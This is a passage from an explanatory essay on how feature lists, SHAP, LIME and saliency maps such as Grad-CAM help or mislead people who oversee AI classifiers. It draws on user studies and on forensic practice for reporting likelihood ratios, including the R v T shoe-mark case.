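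Another problem is that Le and colleagues balanced the training data, giving all seven diagnoses the same number of images. Dermatofibroma, a rare and harmless growth, made up about 1% of the original images but one in seven after balancing. The weights for "mole" depend on the mix of alternatives, so dermatofibroma influences them far more than it would in a clinic.

*Domain 2*, an online supplement to a later skin-cancer study with this kind of tool, lists the seven concepts participants saw. Two of them are called "irregular pigmentation" and a third "dark irregular pigmentation". If all three respond to the same dark area, a model that treats them as independent will count that area three times. The last concept is hair. The study's tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, told participants that the bars show support according to the AI model and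 warned that the tool "can sometimes find wrong evidence or give it the wrong weight".

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have continued to find concepts first and then weigh them. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. One is a 2025 paper by Le's group that uses both named and unnamed concepts. The other is a 2026 method by Parola, Alfeo and Cimino that measures which concepts are present in an explanation of an image classifier and then weighs them. In both, the quality of the concept detector limits the quality of each bar.

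### Why SHAP can put a feature on the other side

Designers who want signed scores are more likely to use SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It also gives each feature a positive or negative number. These numbers look like weights of evidence, but a score of zero means something different on each scale.

Take a classifier whose log odds are a constant plus one weight for each feature:

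$$f(x) = b + w_1(x_1) + w_2(x_2) + \dots + w_n(x_n)$$

SHAP starts with all the features hidden and reveals them one at a time. While a feature is hidden, SHAP fills it in with values from a set of comparison cases and averages the output. Revealing feature $i$ replaces its average weight with its actual weight and leaves every other term alone. The change is therefore the same whatever the order, and the SHAP value is

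$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i) - \text{average of } w_i \text{ over the comparison cases}$$

This assumes that SHAP explains the log odds, not the probability, and that it fills in hidden features independently of the visible ones. If a feature has a weight of +0.2 and its average weight is +0.5, its SHAP value is −0.3. SHAP then displays the feature as counting against the answer, even though it is evidence for it.

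Suppose that a classifier grades the pigment network of a patch in three levels. The figures are again invented:

| Pigment network | Share of moles | Share of melanomas | Weight for "mole", in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 60% | 15% | +6.0 |
| Slightly uneven | 30% | 25% | +0.8 |
| Irregular | 10% | 60% | −7.8 |

The new patch has a slightly uneven network, which is a little more common in moles. Four patches in five are moles, so the prior odds of "mole" are 4 to 1, or +6.0 decibans. With no other features, three displays of the same decision look like this:

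| | Starting point | Slightly uneven network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | +6.0 | +0.8 | +6.8 |
| SHAP, 80% of comparison cases are moles | +7.8 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| SHAP, 50% of comparison cases are moles | +5.8 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

Every row ends at the same odds. In the second row, about half of the comparison cases have a typical network, which is much stronger evidence for a mole than this patch's slightly uneven one, so the network makes the patch look less like a mole than the average case. In the third row, half of the comparison cases are melanomas, so the sign changes and the same network makes the patch look more like a mole than average, even though the patch and the classifier are the same.

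Both methods are valid. The weight of evidence compares moles with melanomas, while SHAP compares this patch with the typical patch. An overseer deciding between two diagnoses usually needs the first comparison, but someone asking why this patch got a lower score than most may prefer the second. Displaying SHAP values under the headings "for" and "against" is risky because readers will take them as evidence.

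In a model of this kind, the two methods always agree on the sign for features that are either present or absent. If the presence of a feature is evidence for a mole, its absence must be evidence against one, and the average weight lies between the two. The methods can disagree only on features with at least three possible values, such as a grade, a diameter or an income.

LIME, a 2016 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, makes small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that for logistic regression, a common classifier with additive log odds, LIME can recover the classifier's own coefficients. LIME and weight of evidence then agree if each feature's weight is taken to be its coefficient multiplied by its value. But this shortcut gives every absent feature a weight of zero. In the earlier example, a typical pigment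 network had a weight of +6.0 decibans for "mole", and the lack of one had a weight of −3.3. The shortcut gives +9.3 and 0 instead, and moves the −3.3 into the constant. The total is still correct, but the list no longer shows the lack of a typical network as evidence against "mole".

LIME also chooses its small changes at random, so an overseer who reopens a case could see different reasons for the same decision. Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP repeatedly on 50 cases from each of four datasets, and each time noted the smallest set of features that made up 80% of the total importance. With LIME, that set was the same on every run for 11 of the 50 heart-disease cases and none of the 50 mobile-phone cases. SHAP was more consistent, giving the same set on every run for 25 of the heart-disease cases and 41 of the mobile-phone cases.

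### What the list describes

A bar that reads "irregular streaks: for melanoma" can mean three different things, depending on where the weights came from.

| Source of the weights | What the bar means | If the "streaks" are really a hair |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with confirmed diagnoses | Streaks are more common in melanomas | The evidence for melanoma is weaker |
| The classifier's own calculation | The streaks raised the classifier's odds of melanoma | The classifier would have given lower odds |
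| A stand-in fitted to the classifier's answers | Streaks are more common in patches that the classifier labels as melanomas | The classifier's answer might not change at all |

A list built from confirmed cases gives evidence about the true answer, so it can serve as a second opinion. If the classifier labels a patch of skin as a mole and the list favours melanoma, at least one of them is wrong. The overseer can't assume the classifier is wrong, because the model used to produce the list is often simpler and less accurate. The list also doesn't show why the classifier gave its answer.

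If the weights come from the classifier's own calculation, they show the overseer what the decision was based on. The house-price trial in *Towards the New XAI* used a naive Bayes classifier, whose likelihoods supply the weights directly. But the weights will normally add up to support the classifier's answer even when it is wrong, because the classifier reached that answer by the same calculation. The overseer has to find mistakes by checking the individual items, for example by noticing that streaks listed as evidence aren't there.

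Even then, the sum of the bars may not match the decision. Le and colleagues compare each answer with all the others combined, one feature at a time, and add the results. With more than two answers, this sum can be badly wrong. Suppose that moles, melanomas and benign keratoses (harmless growths) are equally common. One finding appears in 98% of melanomas, 1.5% of moles and 0.5% of keratoses. Three other findings each appear in 10% of melanomas, 50% of moles and 40% of keratoses. A patch of skin has all four findings. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies these figures and picks "mole", with a probability of 59%. On the list for "mole", the first finding gets −15.2 decibans and the others get +3.0 each, for a total of −6.1. The correct total is +4.6. An overseer who trusted the list would think the decision contradicted the classifier's own evidence, but the error comes from how the list was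 added up. Comparing "mole" with "melanoma" alone gives +2.8, which has the right sign.

A stand-in is the hardest to interpret because it describes patterns in the classifier's answers, not how the classifier reached them. Suppose a classifier labels every large patch as a melanoma and ignores everything else. If 40% of large patches have streaks and 10% of small ones do, the stand-in gives streaks a ratio of 4, or +6 decibans. A clinician who sees that the "streaks" are a hair may cross them off and expect the classifier's case for melanoma to weaken, even though the classifier never used them.

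A stand-in can also turn a classifier's systematic error into strong evidence. In the clinic from the worked case, where one patch in five is a melanoma, irregular streaks would appear in 80 melanomas and 40 moles out of 1,000 patches. Suppose the classifier labels all 120 as melanomas. A stand-in fitted to those labels would treat streaks as decisive evidence of melanoma, because no patch labelled as a mole has them. Confirmed diagnoses would instead give streaks a ratio of 8. For each of the 40 mislabelled moles, the list would therefore show the strongest possible evidence for the wrong answer. A clinician who knows that ordinary moles sometimes have streaks could still notice that "decisive" is too strong, which would be a useful clue about every case with streaks.

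Conti and colleagues created a dataset in which three features determined the answer and seven others were noisy mixtures of those three. They trained a random forest on it and compared LIME's explanations with the three true features and with the forest's own ranking of features. When the mixtures contained little noise, the forest relied heavily on them, and LIME's explanations matched the forest's ranking much better than they matched the true features. The explanations described the classifier correctly, but someone who read them as a description of the world would have drawn the wrong conclusions.

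At moderate noise levels, by contrast, LIME's explanations matched the three true features better than they matched the features the forest used. Conti and colleagues suspect that LIME used too wide a range of similar cases and smoothed over what the forest did near the case being explained, since narrowing the range reduced the mismatch. An expert would have found these explanations convincing because they named the right features, even though the forest relied partly on others, so a sensible list is weak evidence that a classifier works sensibly.

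An odd-looking list is not strong evidence of a mistake either. Conti and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Sex and ticket class are known to have mattered most, but for 27 of 50 passengers, SHAP ranked some other feature in one of the top places. Conti and colleagues suggest that factors such as age mattered more for certain kinds of passenger, which a general rule about sex and class would miss.

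## What unsigned saliency maps show and what users can do with them

A heat map takes much less work to produce than a list of evidence, because nobody has to name features, estimate how common they are or decide which answers to compare. But the two best-known kinds, gradient maps and Grad-CAM, discard the direction of each effect, so an overseer may find evidence against a decision coloured just like evidence for it, or not coloured at all. In experiments, people with saliency maps have mostly been poor at telling when a classifier is wrong. The maps work better for exposing a classifier that uses the wrong part of the image altogether.

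### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how much the classifier's score for an answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, and a neural network can calculate it for every pixel at once by working backwards from the score. If $q_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for the image $x$, the map gives pixel $i$ the value

$$S_i = \left| \frac{\partial q_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

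A colour pixel consists of three numbers, so the method combines three gradients into one value. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) describes the equivalent method for them, which adds up the absolute values of the gradients for those numbers.

Taking the absolute value removes the sign. If brightening one pixel raises the score for "mole" at a rate of 0.3 and brightening another lowers it at the same rate, both pixels get a value of 0.3 and the same colour.

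Keeping the gradient's sign would not be enough to show which pixels count as evidence for "mole", because the gradient describes the effect of making a pixel brighter, not what the pixel contributes at its current brightness. The gradient × input method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value to get a signed contribution, but the sign depends on which brightness counts as zero. Say the first pixel has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06, in favour of "mole", if black counts as zero, but 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.09, against "mole", if mid-grey does. The signs of SHAP values depend on the comparison cases in much the same way.

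If a classifier has only two possible answers, the unsigned gradient maps of their probabilities are identical. The probability of melanoma is 1 minus the probability of a mole, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and taking the absolute value removes the difference in sign. A clinician who opens the melanoma map to check the mole map therefore learns nothing new. With more than two answers, the maps can differ, but they often look alike because the scores depend on the same parts of the image.

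### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the most widely tested saliency method. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, and 57% of them used Grad-CAM.

The method works on one of the network's late layers instead of on pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of coarse grids, and each grid responds to one kind of pattern. Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, describe how they applied Grad-CAM to X-rays of the spine. They calculated the gradient of the class score for every cell of each grid, and averaged these gradients to get one weight per grid. They then multiplied each grid by its weight, added the grids together and stretched the result over the X-ray. Standard Grad-CAM also sets every negative total to zero:

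$$L_c = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Here $A^k$ is grid $k$, and $\alpha_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$.

In this example with invented figures, a network has two grids, one that responds to dark pigment and one that responds to streaks. The weights for "mole" are +1 for pigment and −0.5 for streaks. The weights for "melanoma" are +0.6 for pigment and +0.25 for streaks.

| Part of the image | Pigment | Streaks | Total for "mole" | Grad-CAM, "mole" | Grad-CAM, "melanoma" | "Mole" minus "melanoma" |
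|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the patch | 5 | 0 | +5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| Upper edge | 3 | 0 | +3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| Lower left edge | 1 | 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.6 | −2.6 |
| Bare skin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The streaks on the lower left edge are the only evidence against a mole, but the mole map leaves that edge blank, just as it does the bare skin. Both maps are brightest in the centre because dark pigment raises the scores for both mole and melanoma. The last column is more useful to a clinician because it shows that the centre and upper edge favour a mole, that the streaks favour melanoma, and that the score for mole is only 0.6 higher.

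A blank area can therefore mean different things on different maps. On a gradient map, it means that small changes there would hardly affect the score, but on a Grad-CAM map it can also mean that the area counted against the answer. An overseer who doesn't know which method produced the map can't tell whether a blank area is irrelevant.

### Maps that keep the sign or name a rival

Some methods do keep the sign. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time until every pixel has a share. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) shows an LRP map for a photograph in which a network wrongly detected a train. Red areas support "train", and blue areas count against it. Some lines near the bottom that look like rails are red, which suggests why the network made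 the mistake.

A map can also explain the difference between the scores of two named answers. In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary maps usually give the most weight to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which helps explain the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. A map comparing "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and one comparing "barking" with "walking" highlights "stop".

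A contrastive map can still be unsigned. If the method takes the absolute value of the gradient of the difference, the map shows which words matter to the choice between "barking" and "crying" but not which verb each word favours. The map for "crying instead of barking" would be identical.

Yin and Neubig tested signed maps, with and without a named rival word, on ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw a sentence and two possible next words, and had to say which word GPT-2 had preferred. GPT-2 was right in half of the cases. With no explanation, the students picked the correct word in 75% of the cases where GPT-2 had chosen it and in 52% of the cases where it had not, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap was 28 points with signed gradient × input maps and 31 points with contrastive versions, which name the rival. Naming a rival seems to help a little, but even with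 the contrastive maps the students predicted only 52% of the model's errors.

Contrast may also change an explanation less than expected. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark the words in short biographies that showed someone's occupation. Some explained only why the person had that occupation, while others explained why it was that occupation rather than another. The two sets of markings largely agreed. Contrastive and ordinary maps from three language models also largely agreed with each other. If the same words or pixels matter in both cases, the benefit of a contrastive map must come mostly from its signs and strengths.

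### Predicting when a network is wrong

Researchers often test maps by asking people to predict what a network will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues recruited 64 people with a technical background and asked whether a network based on VGG16, a 2014 design, would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants first saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers, and half also saw LRP maps of the examples. Those with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without.

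People predicted that the network would answer correctly in 67% of cases, when the true figure was 43%. Across all participants, the accuracy of these predictions was 79.4% for animals that the network detected correctly. It was 46.9% for false positives (where the network reported an animal that wasn't there) and 36.7% for false negatives (where it missed one), both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

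Those averages combine people who saw maps with people who didn't. With maps, accuracy was 49.2% for false positives and 43.8% for false negatives. Since half of the participants had maps, the figures without them work out to about 45% and 30%. Accuracy on correct detections was about 79% either way, so nearly all the improvement was on the network's errors, where an overseer needs it. This is only weak evidence, because the test included just eight errors, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about each type of outcome.

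These maps were signed, so a lack of signs can't explain the weak results. Another problem was that maps of animals the network missed highlighted very little. A map can mark evidence that is in the image, but it has no place to mark an ear that the network failed to find. Participants also never saw a map of the photograph they had to judge, although an overseer normally would.

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, asked participants to predict whether a system would correctly answer a question about a picture. They tested this with and without maps of the system's "attention", the weight it gave to each part of that picture. Participants were right 57.2% of the time without maps and 56.9% with them.

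The saliency maps looked much the same whether the system was right or wrong. Ray and colleagues compared them with records of where people look when answering the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. In one example, the system called a dump truck a pickup, and the map correctly highlighted the truck. Participants tended to expect a correct answer whenever the map highlighted the relevant object, so a map like this would encourage them to trust a wrong answer.

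Ray and colleagues then added an "error map". They trained a second model to predict when the system would fail, and used Grad-CAM to show which parts of the image led to that prediction. The two versions paired the error map with different attention maps:

| Display | Expected a correct answer when the system was right | Expected a correct answer when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
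| Ordinary attention map | 63% | 50% | 13 points |
| Error map and attention chosen to differ between right and wrong answers | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Error map and attention trained to match where people look | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

Error maps are somewhat like evidence against an answer, because they give people a reason to doubt it. Both versions improved discrimination. However, the second model predicts failures correctly about 70% of the time, better than any group of participants did. A plain warning that the answer is probably wrong might have worked as well as a map, but no group saw one.

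Newer research has not made maps look much more useful for this task. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of map with 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology. Participants studied maps for one type of object, then judged which of six more images the network, ResNet50 (a 2015 design), would classify correctly. They were wrong about 37% of the time with Grad-CAM, 39% with guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients) and 40% with LIME. The study had no group without maps. ResNet50 classifies roughly three in four images from this collection correctly, so if the sample was typical, someone who expected it to be right every time would have made fewer errors than all three groups.

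Kares and colleagues also found no difference in how much participants trusted the three kinds of map or how satisfied they were with them. Guided backpropagation did best on most of the mathematical measures of map quality, but Grad-CAM was more useful to people. A designer would therefore have learned little about which map helps users by comparing technical scores or asking users which one they liked.

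### What maps do to people's decisions

Predicting a network's behaviour is different from using it to make a good decision. Of the studies in Müller's review, 47 compared performance with and without saliency maps. The maps improved at least one aspect of performance in 55% of these studies, worsened at least one in 30%, and made no difference to at least one in 70%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results.

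Müller found that maps helped people judge the AI mainly when it was wrong, but helped them classify images themselves only when it was right. An overseer does both, and Müller acknowledges that the boundary between the tasks is blurred. For example, someone deciding whether to accept the label "mole" judges the classifier by examining the patch.

Maps often increased people's agreement with the AI without making their decisions more accurate. One of the studies Müller covers is HIVE, a 2022 evaluation by Kim and colleagues. In one of its tasks, people saw an image with four maps, one for each possible class, with the class names hidden. They identified the right class more often than chance, but the maps also led them to accept wrong predictions. Müller suspects this was because the maps for right and wrong predictions looked almost the same.

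Saliency maps can also mislead doctors. In a 2019 study of medical images by Sayres and colleagues, which Müller also covers, maps improved diagnosis only when the patient had the disease, and they led some doctors to diagnose the disease in healthy patients. A bright spot on a scan can look like a sign of disease even if it led the classifier to label the patient healthy.

Maps that look more sensible may make the problem worse. Müller describes an experiment in which maps that highlighted the right object made people agree with the AI whether or not it was correct. An overseer with such maps would approve more wrong decisions without getting better at telling them from correct ones.

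Most of this evidence comes from ordinary people looking at everyday photographs, and almost half of the studies reported no statistical tests. About two thirds of the studies used older networks, either VGG, from 2014, or variants of ResNet, from 2015. More recent evidence from medicine is similar. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) surveyed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and concluded that their real-world effectiveness was limited and inconsistently measured. *Spot the Relevance* (Cabitza, 2026) reports that maps made with Grad-CAM and related methods consistently matched the important areas of radiological images less well than experts' markings did. Newer networks wouldn't restore the sign, because the formulas remove it for any network.

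### Errors that location alone reveals

Maps are most convincing when a classifier uses something it should never use. For example, a chest X-ray classifier might learn that one hospital has sicker patients and use that hospital's label in the corner of the image to predict pneumonia. A map that highlights the corner exposes the problem immediately. Because the label shouldn't affect the prediction at all, the overseer doesn't need to know whether it counted for or against pneumonia.

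For a well-known demonstration, developers deliberately trained a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. Alqaraawi and colleagues recount that participants trusted it less once maps revealed that it relied on the snow. Müller found the most consistent benefits in tasks of this kind. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale, though they did not reject it completely, and more likely to recommend a sound one. AI developers interviewed for other studies also described using maps to find features that a network should not rely on.

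Showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier doesn't reveal every fault. In one of the Adebayo studies, maps helped people notice that a classifier used irrelevant features, but not that its developers had trained it on wrong labels. They also didn't help people understand why a classifier kept confusing two similar species of fox. The maps for both species would highlight the fox, and the mistake was in how the classifier processed that part of the image.

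Grad-CAM can even hide a classifier's reliance on the wrong part of an image. If the hospital label counts against pneumonia but the classifier diagnoses pneumonia anyway, the map for "pneumonia" doesn't highlight the label. An auditor who checks hundreds of images would probably still find the label highlighted on other patients' maps, but an overseer deciding on one patient might miss it.

People can also use maps to learn what to look for. When researchers used maps as feedback in lessons on telling similar categories apart, learners did better on a later test. This could make maps useful for training overseers, even if they help little with individual decisions afterwards.

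### Experiments on the sign itself

One large experiment did isolate the sign, but with text instead of images. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple classifier got 86% of the reviews right. After a short tutorial, each participant judged 20 reviews with one of several kinds of help, with 80 people assigned to each kind.

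Two of the groups saw the same ten important words highlighted in each review, with darker shades for more important words. One group saw all ten in blue, while the other saw words typical of fake reviews in red and words typical of genuine ones in green. People with blue highlights did not do significantly better than people with no help. People with red and green highlights did significantly better than people with blue ones, and got roughly 70% of the reviews right, compared with about 60% without help. Also telling them the classifier's answer made no significant difference.

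The sign clearly mattered. It may have helped people weigh the evidence, or it may only have revealed the classifier's answer. The classifier probably labelled a review covered in red as fake, so anyone who always followed the majority colour would score well without understanding the evidence. Overall accuracy would rise either way, but only people who weighed the evidence would be likely to catch the classifier's mistakes.

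The benefit may also be smaller for experts. Fake reviews tend to mention "Chicago" because people who invent a visit name the city instead of particular places, but few readers would guess this from a blue highlight. A dermatologist who sees streaks highlighted in a skin image already knows that they suggest melanoma, but would still not know whether the classifier had counted them as evidence for or against it.

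The closest test with images is an experiment by Famiglini and colleagues, in which 16 spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays with an AI's help. Half saw ordinary heat maps. The others saw maps that were entirely red if the AI had predicted a fracture and entirely blue if it had not, with stronger colour in more important areas. Accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower with the red or blue maps.

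We can learn little about signed evidence from this result, because the colour showed the AI's overall answer, not whether each area counted for or against it. The groups also differed in how they received that answer, which doctors with ordinary maps got in words and the others had to read from the colour. With eight doctors in each group, a few skilled ones could account for much of the difference.

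Famiglini and colleagues also found that the doctors did better with the finer maps from layer 3 of the network than with the broader ones from layer 4. By contrast, Cabitza found that maps from layer 4 picked out more relevant areas than those from layer 3, so the map that agrees better with experts may not be the one that helps doctors most.

There appears to be no published experiment with images that changes only the sign. Müller's review, whose search ended in February 2024, lists only two studies that varied how a map looks: the X-ray experiment and one that compared a heat map with blurring. Nobody seems to have directly compared a heat map with a signed list of evidence to see which helps overseers catch more wrong decisions.

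A fair test of the sign's effect would use the same classifier, cases and explanation method for two groups. One group would see a signed map for each case. The other would see the same map without signs, with the same areas highlighted at the same strength. Grad-CAM could not provide the unsigned version because it removes some areas altogether. Both groups would need the same training and would see the AI's answer in words, so that the colours would not reveal it to only one group.

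The colours would also hint at the classifier's confidence, since an almost entirely green map suggests a confident decision and a half-red one suggests a close call. Both groups should therefore see the classifier's probability too, or the signed map might perform better only because it also conveys confidence. A third group could see red and green assigned at random, to check whether a patch of red simply makes people reject more decisions. The test would also need plenty of wrong decisions, including some that people can't detect from location alone, and would have to measure separately how often people reject right and wrong decisions.

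Comparing a heat map with a list of evidence would take a larger experiment, because the two differ in more than whether they show signs. If users did better with the list, the reason might be that it names features. Researchers could separate these effects by testing four displays: a map and a list, each with and without signs.

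## The forensic debate over reporting likelihood ratios

Forensic experts have given courts likelihood ratios for decades, so judges and juries have more experience with weighted evidence than overseers of AI do. Most forensic statisticians want the expert to report the ratio and the court to reach the verdict. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object that the ratio depends on modelling choices that the court never sees. Forensic scientists' methods for checking reported ratios would also work for an AI's list of evidence, although an overseer's position differs from a juror's in important ways.

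### What the expert reports and what the court decides

Suppose a burglar broke a window and police found glass on a suspect's jacket. A forensic expert could give the court a verdict ("the glass came from the window"), a posterior probability ("there is a 95% chance the glass came from the window") or a likelihood ratio ("these results are 200 times more probable if the glass came from the window than if it came from somewhere else").

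Most forensic statisticians think the expert should report only the likelihood ratio. A posterior probability also requires prior odds, which depend on alibis, witnesses and other matters that a glass expert has no special knowledge of. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) argues that experts who report posterior probabilities overreach by doing part of the judge and jury's job. The court should supply the prior odds.

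This only works if the court doesn't mistake the ratio for the posterior odds, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Cuellar gives an example adapted from a real murder case. Police found a zipper pull in the defendant's backyard that matched the victim's jacket. There were about 5 million matching pulls in the state, and Cuellar guesses there were 500 million others. A match is certain if the pull came from the jacket and has a probability of about 1% if it didn't, so the ratio is about 101. But if the pull was equally likely to be any of the 505 million, the match only raises the odds that it came from the jacket from 1 in 505 million to about 1 in 5 million. Other evidence against the defendant could make the prior odds much higher, but that is for the court to judge.

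An AI system that labels a patch of skin "mole" is like an expert who gives a verdict. A system that reports "melanoma, 60%" gives a posterior probability, which depends partly on prior odds that usually come from the training data. If half of the training images were melanomas, 60% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. In a clinic where one patch in five is a melanoma, the correct probability would be 27%. An overseer can make this correction if the system reports the likelihood ratio instead of only "60%".

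### The European guideline and its scale

Many professional bodies recommend likelihood ratios. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) lists the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, the Association of Forensic Science Providers in the UK and Ireland, and the National Institute of Forensic Science in Australia and New Zealand. It also lists the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which has more than 60 member laboratories, according to its 2016 primer for lawyers. One member, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, has used the approach in all its departments since 2010.

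The *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) tells experts to compare at least two hypotheses, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. If nobody can state an alternative, the expert must say they cannot assess the value of the findings. The expert should choose hypotheses for their relevance to the case, not to maximise the likelihood ratio.

When the dispute is about what someone did, the expert should write down what they expect to find under each hypothesis before examining anything. In one of the guideline's examples, a suspect is accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. If the accusation is true, the expert expects a lot of glass from both panes on the suspect's clothes, but finds just two fragments, which match one pane. The match counts for the accusation, while the small number of fragments and the lack of glass from the other pane count against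 it. Under the guideline, the expert may not switch to the easier question of whether the two fragments came from that pane, because the answer would leave out the evidence in the suspect's favour.

Experts can report the ratio as a number, in words, or both. The guideline offers this scale as an illustration:

| Likelihood ratio | In decibans | Support for the first hypothesis over the alternative |
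|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 to 10 | 3 to 10 | weak |
| 10 to 100 | 10 to 20 | moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | 20 to 30 | moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 30 to 40 | strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 40 to 60 | very strong |
| 1,000,000 and above | 60 and above | extremely strong |

Ratios below 1 support the alternative on the same scale, so 1/50 is moderate support for it. In the United States, guidelines from SWGDAM, a working group on DNA analysis, require experts to report the ratio whichever side it favours, unless the result rules a person out.

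The European guideline requires experts to work out the ratio first and then look up the matching word. It also requires a laboratory to use one scale for every kind of evidence, so that "strong" means the same for glass as for DNA. The guideline warns that readers may take "weak support" for one hypothesis as support for the other.

On this scale, the irregular streaks in the worked melanoma case give only weak support, with a ratio of 8. The skin tool's top word is "decisive". Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, notes that other scientists call a ratio of 1,000 "decisive", while forensic scientists call it "moderately strong". An overseer who uses two AI tools could easily see the same word used with very different meanings, so each tool should show the ratio alongside the word.

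### The shoe marks in *R v T*

In 2010 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales overturned a murder conviction that rested partly on shoe marks. An expert from the Forensic Science Service had compared the marks with a pair of Nike trainers belonging to T, the defendant. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains how the expert calculated a likelihood ratio. The pattern on the soles appeared on 20% of the shoes that the service had examined, which gave a ratio of 5. About half of the relevant shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. With size and damage included, the combined ratio was roughly 100.

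The expert's report gave none of these numbers and said only that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that T's trainers had made the marks. Under cross-examination, the expert quoted sales figures instead. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole between 1996 and 2006, around 3% of them in T's size, and people in the UK had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. The periods don't match, but these figures suggest that roughly one pair in 13,000 had T's pattern and size. The expert's own ratios for pattern and size implied about one in 50. The jury therefore heard figures that made the match seem much rarer than the expert's calculation did.

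The court said it was "simply wrong in principle" for an expert to leave out how they reached their conclusion. It also thought the data were too poor for any calculation, since the service's database held 8,122 shoes while people bought some 42 million a year. It ruled that footwear experts should not use likelihood ratios, though it accepted them for DNA and possibly for other fields with a firm statistical base. An expert could say that the shoes "could have made" the marks, which the court considered more precise than "moderate support".

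Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the demand for openness but rejected most of the rest. "Could have made" is true of any shoe with the right features, so the phrase doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. It can also make worthless evidence sound damning. In an earlier case, a particle of gunshot residue in Barry George's pocket was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the murder weapon. Saying that the residue "could have come" from the gun would have been true but very misleading.

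They also thought that 8,122 shoes could well be enough for a conclusion as cautious as "moderate support". Shoes taken from suspects may even be a better comparison than national sales, because people who leave marks at crime scenes don't buy the same shoes as everyone else. If the numbers were banned, experts would still rely on judgement, but it would be harder to check, because one expert could say "moderate" where another would say "very strong".

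Course material from the Open University explains that the marks seemed to show damage that T's trainers didn't have. This should have counted against a match, but the expert treated it as neutral by giving it a ratio of 1. If the proper ratio had been 1/5, for example, the overall ratio would have fallen from 100 to 20. Both values count as "moderate support", so a reader who saw only those words couldn't have noticed the difference. An overseer who sees only an AI tool's overall confidence could miss the same kind of mistake.

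The courts soon became more flexible. According to *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012), the Court of Appeal in *R v South* (2011) allowed an expert to give the verbal equivalent of a ratio as long as the expert didn't call it "scientific". A 2013 judgment in The National Archives rejected the argument that experts need statistics to give an opinion on the strength of evidence.

Freckelton, Gill and Nijboer (2012), in *Forensic Statistics and Justice*, thought that lawyers often confused two proposals: that experts should report likelihood ratios, and that courts should use Bayes' theorem to decide guilt. Few statisticians who want experts to report likelihood ratios insist that courts use the theorem. But Freckelton and colleagues thought courts were right to worry about "a false air of authority", because a ratio can depend on many assumptions, some of them very weakly supported.

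### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer developed this worry into a more fundamental objection. Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising one's own beliefs, so jurors should multiply their prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. A juror who uses the expert's ratio instead is following a different formula, which Bayesian theory does not justify. The juror's ratio might differ from the expert's because the juror has other possible sources of the glass in mind, considers some of them more probable than the expert does, or disagrees with the expert's statistical model.

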